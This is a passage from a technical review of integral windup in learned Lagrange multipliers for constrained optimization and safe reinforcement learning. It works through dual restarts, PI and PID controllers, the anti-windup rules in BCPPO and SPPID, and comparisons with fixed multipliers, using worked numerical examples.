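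Smoothing the proportional term delays the point at which it starts to lower λ. In the same example, with a smoothing constant of 0.95, the smoothed error takes 32 updates to turn negative after the violations end, and the proportional term raises λ until then. The immediate drop to zero in the earlier calculation therefore applies only without smoothing. A 32-update delay was minor for Stooke and colleagues, who trained Doggo for about 3,000 updates, but it would take up 6% of a 500-update run.

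The best smoothing constant depends on how noisy the constraint measurements are. Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across demographic groups. With no smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and made the multipliers unstable. With a constant of 0.99, training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. They recommend no smoothing when the constraint can be measured exactly.

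The type of average also matters. In *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025), simple and linearly weighted moving averages removed fast oscillations but noticeably delayed the response, while an exponential average, the type used here, kept it fast. That experiment smoothed a controller's actions, not its measurements, so it shows only that the delay from smoothing depends on the filter.

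### Work since 2022

Sohrabi and colleagues measured over-conservatism more clearly than either earlier paper, though outside reinforcement learning. They trained an image classifier under the constraint that each layer use at most 30% of its capacity. With gradient ascent, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below that limit. Adding a proportional term left them between 1.7 points below and 0.1 points above it, and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%. In a related test with one limit for the whole network, raising the proportional gain reduced over-conservatism until the network began to break the constraint.

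They also show that ordinary momentum, which adds a decaying average of past steps to each new one, is equivalent to a controller with a negative proportional gain. A momentum constant of 0.9 with step size α corresponds to K_I = 10α and K_P = −90α. The negative gain makes the multiplier rise faster as the violation shrinks, which is the opposite of what is needed to offset a high integral. Adam also uses momentum, but the equivalence is not exact because Adam rescales each step.

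*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) still uses the 2020 update, with a floor at zero and no ceiling on the integral, and applies it to a new cost estimate. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) integrates the difference between the multiplier in use and the stored value, rather than raw violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* derives a minimum setting for its disturbance estimator, because PID gains that work in one environment can cause oscillation or divergence in another.

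## Resetting the multiplier to zero once the constraint holds (2022)

Setting λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds discards all past violations at once, whereas a forgetting integral discards them gradually. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) introduced this more drastic rule as the "dual restart", because optimization theory calls the multiplier a dual variable. The paper uses it to train sparse neural networks, which do without many of their neurons, rather than reinforcement learning agents, so the results show that the rule counters windup but not how it would affect a safe agent.

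### The sparsity task

Each neuron, or each output channel of a convolutional layer, has a random gate. Training adjusts the network's weights and the probability that each gate is open, and the finished network omits the neurons and channels whose gates are closed. The cost J_C is the density, the expected share of open gates, and the limit d is a target such as 30%. Training minimizes loss instead of maximizing reward.

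A fixed penalty on density was hard to tune. In one image classifier, density stayed above 80% as the penalty rose by several orders of magnitude, then suddenly fell below 40%. A learned multiplier reached the density targets, but it wound up because the network started much denser than the target. The multiplier then closed more gates than the limit required.

Density cannot fall below zero, so the usual limit on how fast λ can unwind applies. With a 30% target, one update can lower λ by at most 0.3η, while a fully dense network raises it by 0.7η. With a 10% target, the largest possible increase is nine times the largest possible decrease.

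### The reset rule and its justification

The rule keeps gradient ascent while the constraint is violated:

λ ← λ + η(J_C − d) if J_C > d

λ ← 0 otherwise.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues justify the second line with game theory. They treat training as a game in which the network minimizes the training loss plus λ(J_C − d) and the multiplier maximizes it. If the network stays fixed at a density below d, λ(J_C − d) is negative for every positive λ, so the multiplier's best response is λ = 0. If the density is above d, the best response is an infinite λ, which a program can't use, so they still raise λ gradually in that case.

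The best response to the current network can differ from λ*, the multiplier at the solution. According to the *Overview of Constrained Optimization* in the documentation for Cooper, a library created by Gallego-Posada and Ramirez, a constraint that holds with equality at the solution has a positive multiplier. The reset therefore discards a penalty that the network needs, unless the best permitted network is comfortably under the limit and λ* is zero.

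### Results with and without resets

Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, LeNet5, to recognize handwritten digits under density limits of 30% and 70%. Without resets, the density fell well below the target, and the lost capacity slowed learning. With resets, λ dropped to zero when the density reached the target, and the training loss fell faster. The density then rose slightly above the target until λ grew again. All the LeNet5 models ended at or below their targets.

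The paper shows the comparison only as curves and gives no number for the improvement in loss. The comparison is still good evidence that windup is the cause, since both runs use the same step size and differ only in the reset.

The larger experiments all use resets, and none was repeated without them for comparison. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, eight ResNet50 networks had targets of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. All eight finished above target, as the reset rule would lead one to expect, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

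Resets also don't correct over-conservatism from other sources. Some WideResNet models ended with about 60% of a layer's gates closed when the target was 30%. Gallego-Posada and colleagues traced this to weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because the network could reduce the penalty by closing gates. They fixed it by stopping weight decay from influencing the gates.

### The cycle on a binding constraint

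Suppose the robot from the earlier example, with d = 25, λ* = 2 and η = 0.01, learns slowly. In a deliberately crude model, its cost, in hazard steps per episode, changes by 2.5 × (2 − λ) at each update. The cost rises by 5 per update without a penalty and stays constant at λ = 2. The robot starts at the cost limit, with λ just reset to zero.

| Update | Measured cost | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|
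| 0 | 25.0 | 0 (reset) |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 56.7 | 2.18 |
| 15 | 47.0 | 3.55 |
| 19 | 29.2 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 24.2 | 0 (reset) |
| 21 | 29.2 | 0.04 |

Optimizing for reward raises the cost until λ passes 2. The cost then falls, but λ keeps growing until the limit is met. Resetting λ to zero then starts the cycle again. The robot breaks the limit on 19 of every 20 updates, and its cost averages about 45.

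Part of this result doesn't depend on the crude model. Between two resets the cost is above the limit at every update, because otherwise a reset would have occurred, and it falls only after λ has passed λ*. Without noise, each cycle therefore adds at least λ*/η = 200 to the running sum of violations. No period below the limit offsets this, so the reset replaces windup with a steady-state violation.

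In this model, the peak excess over the limit is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the policy's speed to the multiplier's, η. If the policy learned a hundred times more slowly, the cost would peak at about 28 instead of 57. This may be why the density only bounced slightly. A 200-epoch run on the digits contains about 78,000 batches, so the multiplier can respond long before the gates have moved far.

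A cycle isn't inevitable even when the constraint binds. If the cost approaches 25 from above and never reaches it, λ can settle at 2 and no reset occurs. But a single measurement at or below 25 sets λ to zero.

Sohrabi and colleagues name three ways this can happen: the constraint estimate may be noisy, rounding errors may make a binding constraint look slack, or the constraint may hold only for a moment. The sparsity task avoids noise because a formula gives the exact density from the gates' parameters. In reinforcement learning, noise would be the main problem, because a robot's cost is estimated from a handful of episodes.

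Noise alone can keep the cost above the limit. Suppose the robot can again earn 20√c with c hazard steps, and the measured cost has a standard deviation of 10 around the true cost. If p is the chance of a reset and m is the average amount by which the measured cost exceeds the limit on the other updates, λ averages ηm(1 − p)/p. At a true cost of 39, about 9% of measurements fall to 25 or below and reset λ, which averages 1.6. At that multiplier, 39 hazard steps is optimal for this robot, so a slowly changing policy stays there. Under gradient ascent, the same noise would largely cancel and the cost would stay near 25.

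### Partial and delayed resets

A partial reset keeps a fraction of λ. The table shows the effect of three versions on the robot in the cycle above. The last column shows their effect on the wound-up multiplier from the strict limit d = 1, where λ was 12.4 and the cost dropped to zero.

| Rule on a compliant update | Range of λ in the cycle | Peak cost (d = 25) | Average cost (d = 25) | Updates from 12.4 to 2 or less (d = 1) |
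|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set λ to zero | 0 to 4 | 57 | 45 | 1 |
| Halve λ | 1.3 to 2.7 | 36 | 32 | 3 |
| Cut λ by a tenth | 1.9 to 2.1 | 27 | 26 | 18 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.4 to 3.6 | 50 | 25 | 1,040 |

Of the four, only gradient ascent has an average cost equal to the limit, although its cost swings between zero and 50 because the model has no damping. Cutting λ by a tenth looks like the best compromise. Its average cost is one hazard step per episode above the limit, but it removes the excess λ in 18 updates instead of 1,040. Repeated cuts shrink λ exponentially, as some later anti-windup controllers also do. With noisy costs, even small cuts would happen too often and keep the average cost further above the limit.

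The other variant resets only after sustained compliance, for example ten compliant updates in a row. A robot parked in a corner would trigger this reset after ten updates, whatever the limit. A robot that hovers at the limit, with an even chance of measuring above or below it at each update, would trigger it about once in 2,000 updates, so a 500-update run would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a false reset. But a slow oscillation can also stay below the limit for ten updates, so the delay protects against noise better than against oscillation.

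A third option is to reset only when the cost is far below the limit, say under half of it. The original rule resets the multiplier at a cost of 24 as well as at zero, although only zero suggests collapse. Gallego-Posada and colleagues tested only the full reset, so these comparisons come from the model rather than experiments.

### Resets against a PI controller

Sohrabi and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2022 paper, compared resets with gradient ascent and with a proportional-integral (PI) controller. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with one density limit for the whole network and five seeds per setting. Each cell gives the final density relative to the limit, in percentage points, then the test accuracy.

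| Density limit | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with resets | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −12.6, 88.2% | +1.4, 88.3% | +0.1, 88.5% |
| 50% | −17.0, 87.9% | +2.0, 88.3% | +0.2, 88.1% |
| 30% | −13.9, 86.4% | +1.3, 87.6% | −0.2, 87.4% |
| 10% | −0.9, 81.9% | +0.4, 85.5% | −0.2, 83.4% |

Resets almost eliminated the overshoot, but every average with resets was still above the limit. The PI controller came closer to the limit in all four rows. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy, and some of the accuracy with resets may come from the extra density. The controller also benefited from tuning, since its proportional gain ranged from 1.6 to 14.4 across the four limits, while resets add no setting to tune.

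When each layer had its own limit, the strictest limit, 10%, produced a result resembling over-conservative collapse. Gradient ascent left some layers with practically no open gates, and test accuracy was 49.6%. Resets kept every layer between the limit and 1.6 points above it, and test accuracy was 73.1%. The PI controller's test accuracy was only 42.8% and varied widely between seeds, although its training accuracy was nearly as high as with resets. At the three looser limits, test accuracy with resets and with the controller differed by at most a point.

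The paper's main text labels its table of layer results as using a 30% limit, but the appendix lists the same figures under 70%, and only a 70% limit is consistent with the relative violations listed there. The overshoot of 5.2 to 27.8 points under gradient ascent is therefore for the 70% limit. At the 30% limit, gradient ascent overshot by 17.0 to 24.8 points.

In another experiment, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, on 70 flower measurements. Each measurement supplies one constraint, and the constraints for the points nearest the boundary bind. The optimal multipliers are unique and can be computed. Resets produced erratic multipliers on a binding constraint, and only the PI controller converged to the correct values. Every method that didn't diverge still classified all the points correctly, so the failure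 would not have shown up in the accuracy.

In the sparsity task with a 30% limit, only the PI controller ended with a multiplier above zero. Sohrabi and colleagues then used the final multipliers as fixed penalties in new runs. Two values from the PI controller gave densities close to the target, while the zero multiplier from gradient ascent left the network fully dense.

*Constrained Optimizer*, a page from the Cooper library's older documentation, lists the reset as an option called dual_restarts, which is off by default. *Cooper* (2025), the paper on the library, includes the PI controller among its update rules but does not mention dual restarts. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes the plain gradient-ascent update.

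### Resets in safe reinforcement learning

No controlled test of multiplier resets in safe reinforcement learning appears to exist. The closest result is theoretical. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a fixed policy the best multiplier between 0 and λ_max is zero when the cost is below the limit and λ_max when it is above. The reset rule matches the first case. Yu and colleagues treat this switching between extremes, known as bang-bang control, as a fault to remove, even when the cost estimates are exact.

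Their replacement computes λ afresh from each batch of episodes, so it keeps no running sum that could wind up. The penalty depends on the average cost and on a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return. If every episode had the same cost c, the formula would reduce to

λ = β(2c − d),

clipped to the allowed interval, where β is a setting. The penalty would start at half the limit, before any violation. With d = 25 and λ* = 2, the cost settles exactly at the limit if β = 0.08. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the exact optimum when β matches λ* in this way, and otherwise they only bound the violation. Without a running sum, the user again needs to know λ*.

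Resetting the multiplier only once, when the task or cost limit changes, would avoid the repeated cycle. This would help most when λ* falls sharply. If a new task shrinks every reward tenfold, λ* drops from 2 to 0.2, and under a limit of d = 1 gradient ascent would need at least 180 updates to lower λ that far. If the limit becomes stricter, λ* usually rises, and a reset would lower a multiplier that is already too low. With Adam, the reset should also clear the optimizer's running averages, which otherwise still reflect the old task.

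Temporary violations also matter more in safe reinforcement learning than in training sparse networks. A network that is too dense halfway through training does no harm, because only the finished network matters, but a robot that learns in the real world enters the hazards in every cycle. A test of resets would therefore have to report both the total cost during training and the final policy's cost. It should also include a limit close to zero, the worst case for windup.

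## Anti-windup controllers in BCPPO and SPPID (2026)

A reset depends on the measured cost, whereas classical anti-windup rules alter the running sum only while the controller's output is at a bound. In 2026, two papers applied these rules to Lagrange multipliers. *BCPPO* (August) uses conditional integration in a safe reinforcement learning agent. *SPPID* (September) builds back-calculation into a general method for constrained optimization.

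### Conditional integration and back-calculation

Conditional integration stops adding error to a controller's integral while the computed output is outside the allowed range and the error would push it further out. Checking the error's direction lets the integral come down while the output is still at its bound. IEEE describes a simpler form that halts integration whenever it detects saturation.

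Back-calculation keeps summing but adds a correction:

I ← I + K_I e + ρ(sat(u) − u),

where e is the error and ρ a gain that determines how quickly the output returns to its range. Inside the range the correction is zero. Above the upper bound it is negative and pulls the integral down. The second cruise controller of Murray and Åström works this way. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) credits the method to Fertik and Ross (1967) and counts it among the earliest anti-windup techniques. Both rules are now routine, and MathWorks offers them as options in the PID Controller block of its engineering software.

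In the earlier robot example, d = 25, λ is capped at 10 and the integral gain is 0.01. The cost is 125 for 30 updates and then zero. The output is the integral term alone.

| Rule | Integral term after 30 updates | Update at which λ leaves the cap | Updates until λ is 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 81 | 112 |
| Conditional integration | 10 | 1 | 32 |
| Back-calculation, ρ = 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 35 |

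Conditional integration gives the same result here as projecting λ itself. Back-calculation lets the integral term settle slightly above the cap, where the correction of −0.5 × 2 = −1 per update cancels the error's contribution of +1.

Both rules require knowing where the output saturates. In the car, this is the throttle's physical limit. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy update saturates, but the rules use bounds on λ that the user picks. With a cap of 50 and a strict limit of d = 1, the ten bad updates of the running example never bring λ to its cap, so neither rule takes effect and λ comes down as slowly as before. A rule that stopped the summing while the policy update was at its size limit would be closer to the throttle case, but neither 2026 paper includes one.

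### The controller in BCPPO

Dongsheng Hou, Yanqiao Chen and Yuhan Rui designed BCPPO, a variant of PPO, for tasks where high costs are rare. It trains five cost critics and penalizes actions on which their predictions disagree. The multiplier λ weights the cost and this penalty together. The algorithm first rescales the reward and cost signals to zero mean and unit variance, so λ = 50 gives cost fifty times the weight of reward whatever the units of the task.

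After each batch of experience, the controller computes the error e, which is the average cost per step minus a per-step limit. It then computes

Ĩ = I + e

u = λ + K_P e + K_I Ĩ + K_D (e − e_prev)

and sets λ to u, clipped to the interval from 0 to 50. The gains are K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05.

The candidate Ĩ becomes the new integral unless u is beyond a bound and the error would push u further out. In that case, the controller keeps the old I. It therefore does not integrate positive errors while λ is at its upper bound of 50, or negative errors while λ is at its lower bound of 0.

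Hou and colleagues prove that the stored integral cannot grow during an unbroken stretch of outward saturation. This follows because the rule rejects every candidate in that stretch. They add that the result does not establish convergence of the multiplier, the policy or the constrained problem as a whole.

### Five updates at the cap

Suppose λ and I start at zero and the robot's cost exceeds the limit by 1 per step at every update. After 60 updates, I is 60 and λ is 48.65. Over the next five updates, λ reaches its cap and stays there.

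| Update | u with the rule | I with the rule | u without the rule | I without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 50.07 | 60 | 50.07 | 61 |
| 62 | 51.42 | 60 | 51.44 | 62 |
| 63 | 51.42 | 60 | 51.46 | 63 |
| 64 | 51.42 | 60 | 51.48 | 64 |
| 65 | 51.42 | 60 | 51.50 | 65 |

λ is 50 in every row under both versions, so the difference shows only once the violations stop. Suppose that the cost then drops to zero under a limit of 0.65 per step, which BCPPO's experiments use for the navigation tasks. The error is now −0.65, and λ starts to fall only when K_I I drops below 0.13, that is, when I drops below 6.5. This happens at the 83rd update with the rule and at the 91st without it.

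The rule helps little after only five updates at the cap. After 500, λ would start to fall at the 852nd update without the rule and still at the 83rd with it, because the delay no longer depends on how long the multiplier was saturated. The whole remaining delay comes from the 60 units that the integral gathered on the way up, which the rule does not remove. A lower cap, for example one computed from a safe policy's return and margin, would stop that growth sooner.

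This example omits a step described in the main text of *BCPPO*. When the multiplier is saturated and the error reverses, the controller clips the stored integral to help λ return to its range. The paper gives no bounds for this clipping, and its appendix says only that the integral may unwind. Tight bounds could remove most of the 82-update wait.

### Errors summed twice

The 60 updates took λ to almost 50 because BCPPO's published formula sums the errors twice. It adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous λ, which already contains the earlier terms. In the usual PID update, which Stooke and colleagues introduced for multipliers, λ equals the sum of the three terms. With the same gains and an error of 1, that update would give λ = 0.2 + 0.02 × 60 = 1.4 after 60 updates.

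Each term therefore has a different role. Adding K_P e to the previous λ at every update makes K_P a step size for gradient ascent. The changes K_D (e − e_prev) add up to K_D times the current error, so K_D acts as a proportional gain. The integral term becomes a sum of sums, which grows with the square of time.

A standard way to avoid windup is the velocity form, in which a controller computes how much its output should change and adds that change to its previous, already clipped output. Control Guru, a teaching site on industrial control, notes that this form inherently avoids windup. The controller keeps no separate integral, and clipped gradient ascent works the same way. BCPPO's formula also starts from the previous output, but it adds a separate integral, which brings back the stored error that the velocity form avoids.

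The second sum also makes the multiplier lag further behind the cost. When the cost oscillates, a single sum lags it by a quarter of a cycle and a double sum by half a cycle, so with the double sum alone λ would be highest when the cost is lowest. With BCPPO's gains, the second sum outweighs the first in any oscillation that takes more than about 63 updates per cycle.

The formula could be a misprint, but the appendix repeats the gains and the rejection rule without giving a different update, and the proposition refers to the same candidate values. If the program uses the usual PID form instead, the cap hardly matters. With an error of 1, the integral would have to reach 2,490 before λ hit 50, and in most of the experiments a million-step run contains about 977 updates.

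Taken literally, the formula can also cause windup in the opposite direction. In the example with the rule, λ falls from 50 to 0 over 88 updates while I falls from about 6 to −50. The rule does not prevent this because λ stays between its bounds. If violations then resumed with an error of 1, λ would stay at zero for 39 updates before it began to rise. The unspecified clipping step may help here too.

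### What the ablation measured

To test the rejection rule, Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with a version that still clips λ but always adds the error to the integral. They used two navigation tasks, Button1 (pressing the correct buttons) and Push1 (pushing a box), as well as Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained each version for 500,000 steps with five random seeds.

Training replaces the tasks' own safety costs with a synthetic cost, which is a small penalty for large actions plus a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the robot's observation vector has a norm above 15. Each trained policy runs for 20 test episodes. The measure of rare harm is the mean cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which here is the cost of the single worst one. Each table cell gives the return, the average cost per step, and the worst episode's cost per step, in that order.

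| Task | Cost limit | With anti-windup | Without anti-windup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | 0.65 | 16.3, 0.285, 0.414 | 14.4, 0.452, 0.668 |
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.149, 0.290, 0.515 | 0.398, 0.329, 0.554 |
| Hopper | 0.0159 | 851, 0.007, 0.007 | 340, 0.008, 0.008 |

Without the rule, the worst-episode cost rose in all three tasks, but only the increase on Button1 was large. On Hopper, the increase was one unit in the last printed digit. The increase on Button1 was 0.254, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.325 and 0.165, and Hou and colleagues say that the overlap prevents any claim of significance.

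The results provide little evidence about reward lost to windup. Removing the protection raised the agents' average cost in every task, whereas it should have made them more cautious and lowered their cost if the integral had wound up at its upper limit. Return fell on Button1 and Hopper and rose on Push1, with large variation in every task. On Hopper, the standard deviation of the full method's return (1,160) is larger than the average return.

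Windup at the lower bound fits the results better. The multiplier λ was positive in only 14.2% of logged policy updates across the 25 main runs, and in 7.6% on Button1. When λ is zero, the rule stops the integral I from falling during long periods of compliance. Suppose a Button1 agent has an average cost of 0.15, close to BCPPO's average in the main runs, for 100 updates. Without the rule, I falls to −50. If violations then start with an error of 1, λ stays at zero until the 41st update. With the rule, I stays at zero during compliance, so λ rises at the first violation and is about 25 by the 41st update.

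This is the same fault as the drift of the softplus parameter. The explanation is still an inference, because the ablation table omits the integral and the time λ spent at each bound. To check it, the paper rightly proposes logging the saturated intervals and comparing the integral and the multiplier with and without the rule.

### Low reward without a multiplier

The main experiment trained seven methods on five tasks for a million steps, with five seeds each. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower worst-episode cost than BCPPO on any task. But BCPPO's results on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, look like over-conservative collapse. Its average cost there was 0.117, about 3% of the limit of 3.4, and its return was 1,287. PPO-Lagrangian, run from the OmniSafe library, had a return of 3,943 and a cost of 0.480, also far below the limit.

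A high multiplier cannot explain BCPPO's low return on Ant, because λ was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates there. When λ is zero, BCPPO's policy update is the same as ordinary PPO's. The two other PPO variants that Hou and colleagues wrote themselves had even lower returns on Ant (910 and 797), so the difference more likely comes from the PPO implementation or its settings. Return and cost alone would have suggested windup, so the multiplier log was needed to rule it out.

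The Hopper results are harder to interpret. The limit is strict, the multiplier was positive in 27.9% of updates, and BCPPO earned 773 while CPO earned 2,341 at nearly the same cost. Windup could account for some of that difference. But the two other in-house methods also earned only 607 and 533, so a weaker PPO could also explain it.

### The controller in SPPID

Veronica Centorrino, Rawan Hoteit, Efe Balta and John Lygeros of ETH Zürich study a wider class of problems, in which a program minimizes f(x) subject to equality constraints and to inequality constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0. In safe reinforcement learning, x would be the policy's parameters, f the negative return and g the error J_C − d. A cost limit is an inequality constraint, and for these SPPID has no derivative term. Its controller is

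μ = max(0, ξ + k_p g)

dξ/dt = k_i (μ − ξ),

where μ is the multiplier that acts on x, and ξ is the stored integral. The variables change continuously in time instead of in discrete updates.

The second equation is back-calculation in compact form. Write u = ξ + k_p g for the output before clipping. Then

μ − ξ = k_p g + (μ − u).

The first part is the ordinary integrator's input, and the second is the difference between the clipped and unclipped outputs. While u is positive, the two outputs are equal and dξ/dt = k_i k_p g, so ξ sums the errors as usual. While u is negative, μ is zero and dξ/dt = −k_i ξ, so ξ decays exponentially towards zero. Centorrino and colleagues prove that ξ never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

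A parked robot with a limit of 25 has g = −25. If ξ = 10 and k_p = 1, then u = −15 and μ = 0, so the penalty disappears at once. The ordinary input is −25 and the correction is +15, so dξ/dt is initially −10 k_i. The integral halves every 0.69/k_i units of time and is about 0.5 after 3/k_i. Without the correction, it would cross zero after 0.4/k_i and reach −65 by 3/k_i, and the penalty would return late when violations resumed.

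The correction therefore slows the integral's fall. In general,

dξ/dt = k_i × max(−ξ, k_p g),

and since g cannot be less than −d, ξ never falls faster than k_i k_p d. This is the same bound that makes the ordinary multiplier unwind slowly, so SPPID's rule does not drain an excessive integral any faster.

As in the PID update, only the proportional term shortens the over-cautious phase. In the table, ξ starts at 10, with k_p = 1 and a cost of zero.

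| Cost limit d | μ at the start | dξ/dt at the start | Time until μ is 2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | −10 k_i | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 k_i | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 k_i | 0.6/k_i |
| 1 | 9 | −k_i | 7/k_i |

At d = 1, the output is not saturated, so back-calculation plays no part until ξ has fallen to 1.

The clipped multiplier update is a special case of this controller. If ξ advances in time steps of length Δt = 1/k_i, its new value is max(0, ξ + k_p g), which is gradient ascent with step size k_p, clipped at zero.

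SPPID puts no upper bound on μ, so a constraint that no x can satisfy makes ξ grow without limit. If the same equations capped μ at λ_max, then dξ/dt at the cap would be k_i (λ_max − ξ), which would pull ξ towards λ_max. This would correct the fault in OmniSafe's PID code. It would also keep the integral lower than BCPPO's rule does in the example above, where the integral I had grown to 60 before λ saturated.

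### Convergence and its conditions

The main convergence result assumes that f and g are convex and smooth, any equality constraints are linear, and some point strictly satisfies every inequality. Under these assumptions, the variables converge for any positive gains to the set of points that meet the standard optimality conditions. If f is strictly convex and the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, that set is a single point. Unlike the proof for Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, this proof does not require the multiplier to change more slowly than x.

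The proof uses an energy that never increases. With only inequality constraints, it is

V = ½‖x − x*‖² + (ξ − ξ*)²/(2 k_i k_p),

where x* and ξ* are the values at the optimum. Along any path V falls at a rate of at least (μ − ξ)²/k_p. While the output is unsaturated, this equals k_p g², so the proportional term removes energy whenever the constraint error is not zero.

The energy also limits how far the integral can wind up, although Centorrino and colleagues do not use it for this. Since V cannot exceed its starting value, ξ can exceed ξ* by at most the square root of (ξ₀ − ξ*)² + k_i k_p ‖x₀ − x*‖², where the subscript 0 marks starting values. If ξ₀ = 0, ξ* = 2, k_i k_p = 0.01 and x₀ is 100 units from x*, ξ can reach at most 12.2. Starting farther from the optimum or integrating faster raises the limit.

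Under the stronger assumptions that f is strongly convex with bounded curvature and the constraints are linear and independent, the distance between any two paths shrinks exponentially, and the paper gives a formula for the rate. The guaranteed rate goes to zero as the proportional gain k_p grows, because a very large gain keeps pushing the output into saturation.

A neural network policy satisfies none of the convexity assumptions, and reinforcement learning adds noisy estimates and discrete updates. Centorrino and colleagues leave discrete-time versions and nonconvex problems to future work. Even where the theorem applies, it does not rule out a long over-cautious phase before convergence.

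### The three test problems

The experiments cover optimization and control, and none involves training a reinforcement learning agent. The first is a standard nonconvex test problem with four variables and three inequality constraints, started from ten random points. SPPID computes the search direction for another optimizer, and this combination beat a recent feedback-linearization method by several orders of magnitude. Higher proportional and integral gains brought the iterates closer to the known solution.

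The second is a pricing game in which a leader sets prices over ten periods and a follower chooses how much to produce. Raising the proportional gains for both kinds of constraint sped up convergence, but when the gain for the inequality constraints went from 45 to 60, the controller saturated and convergence worsened.

The third balances a simulated inverted pendulum that starts 45 degrees from upright, by solving an optimization problem at each control step. SPPID's derivative term, which applies only to equality constraints, allowed time steps ten times longer. Without it, 500 iterations per control step were not enough, and the comparison run used 2,500.

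No experiment switches off the feedback from μ to ξ, so none isolates the effect of anti-windup. The pricing game does help in choosing k_p, because it shows that the penalty vanishes when g falls below −ξ/k_p. With ξ = 10, that happens 10 units below the limit if k_p = 1, but only 0.17 units below it if k_p = 60. With noisy cost estimates, the higher gain could switch the penalty on and off from one update to the next, much like the high-gain controller in Stooke and colleagues' experiments.

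## Learned multipliers against the best fixed one on eight tasks (2025–2026)

A fixed multiplier keeps no running sum, so it cannot wind up. Training the same agent with many fixed values therefore gives a baseline for judging how much reward a learned multiplier loses. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for PPO on four navigation tasks, and its March 2026 revision extends it to eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

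In the first version, Spoor and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps under a cost limit of 25. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers with ten random seeds each and plotted the final return and cost against λ. They took the λ at which the cost curve crosses the limit as the best fixed value, λ*. In the revision, they trained for 35 million steps, tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and compared them with gradient ascent and the PID update at cost limits of 10 and 25. The revision includes 2,480 runs, 2,000 of them with fixed multipliers.

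In the first version, λ* rose with task difficulty from Circle1 to Goal1 to Button1, then fell for Push1, the hardest of the four, so difficulty does not reliably predict λ*. These experiments did not correct for reward scale, which may explain some of the differences in λ*.

### The return-cost frontier

The return-cost frontier is the curve of the best return any policy can achieve at each level of cost. Its slope at the limit d is λ*, the extra return from allowing one more unit of cost. An agent trained with a fixed λ moves to the point where the slope equals λ. If λ is higher than λ*, the curve is steeper at that point and the cost is below d.

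The slope also bounds the loss. Suppose a multiplier λ above λ* moves the agent from cost d down to cost c. Between these two points the slope lies between λ* and λ, so

λ*(d − c) ≤ lost return ≤ λ(d − c).

The table applies this to three invented frontiers that all give a return of 100 at a cost of 25. The first is for the hazard-crossing robot from the earlier examples.

| Best return at cost c | λ* at the limit of 25 | Result if λ is 10% too high | Result if λ is twice λ* |
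|---|---|---|---|
| 20√c | 2 | 90.9 at cost 20.7 | 50 at cost 6.3 |
| 90 + 2√c | 0.2 | 99.1 at cost 20.7 | 95 at cost 6.3 |
| 50 + 2c | 2 | 50 at cost 0 | 50 at cost 0 |

The first two agents reduce cost by the same amount, but the second loses a tenth as much return because its frontier is a tenth as steep, so windup would do it little harm. The third frontier is a straight line, so even a slightly excessive λ drives the agent to zero cost.

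In the first version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues trained gradient-ascent agents under six cost limits from 10 to 200, and return rose almost linearly with cost on all four tasks. They don't know whether this comes from how the tasks define reward and cost. A nearly straight frontier would help explain why only multipliers close to λ* gave high returns in their experiments. But their fixed multipliers did produce intermediate costs on average, so either the frontiers bend slightly or the agents stopped short of the optimum.

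A straight frontier also gives a learned multiplier an advantage over every fixed one. In the third row, any λ below 2 makes the agent incur as much cost as it can, any λ above 2 makes it incur none, and at exactly 2 all cost levels score the same, so no fixed value holds the cost at 25. Gradient ascent can keep the cost near 25 on average by moving λ back and forth across 2.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* measures how a high λ affects return by testing already trained agents at eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. It sets the cap, λ_max, to the largest value up to which the mean return stays above 75% of the return at λ = 0. In CarGoal, where a wheeled robot drives to a series of goals, even 0.3 clearly lowered the return. Because training is over, the sweep separates the effect of λ on the agent's behavior from the effect of an early penalty on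 what it learns.

### How the learned multipliers compared

In the first version, gradient ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned more reward on Button1 and Push1. This may be because, in the learning curves, agents with a fixed λ* improved gradually and cautiously, whereas agents with a learned multiplier first pursued reward and then came back under the limit.

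The learned multiplier λ started at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035. If the optimizer is Adam, λ needs about 114 updates to reach 4, which at 20,000 steps per update is 2.3 million steps, or nearly a quarter of the run. During that time the agent learns the task under a light penalty. A fixed multiplier of 4 applies in full from the first update, when the agent earns almost nothing, so it may learn to avoid cost before it learns to reach goals.

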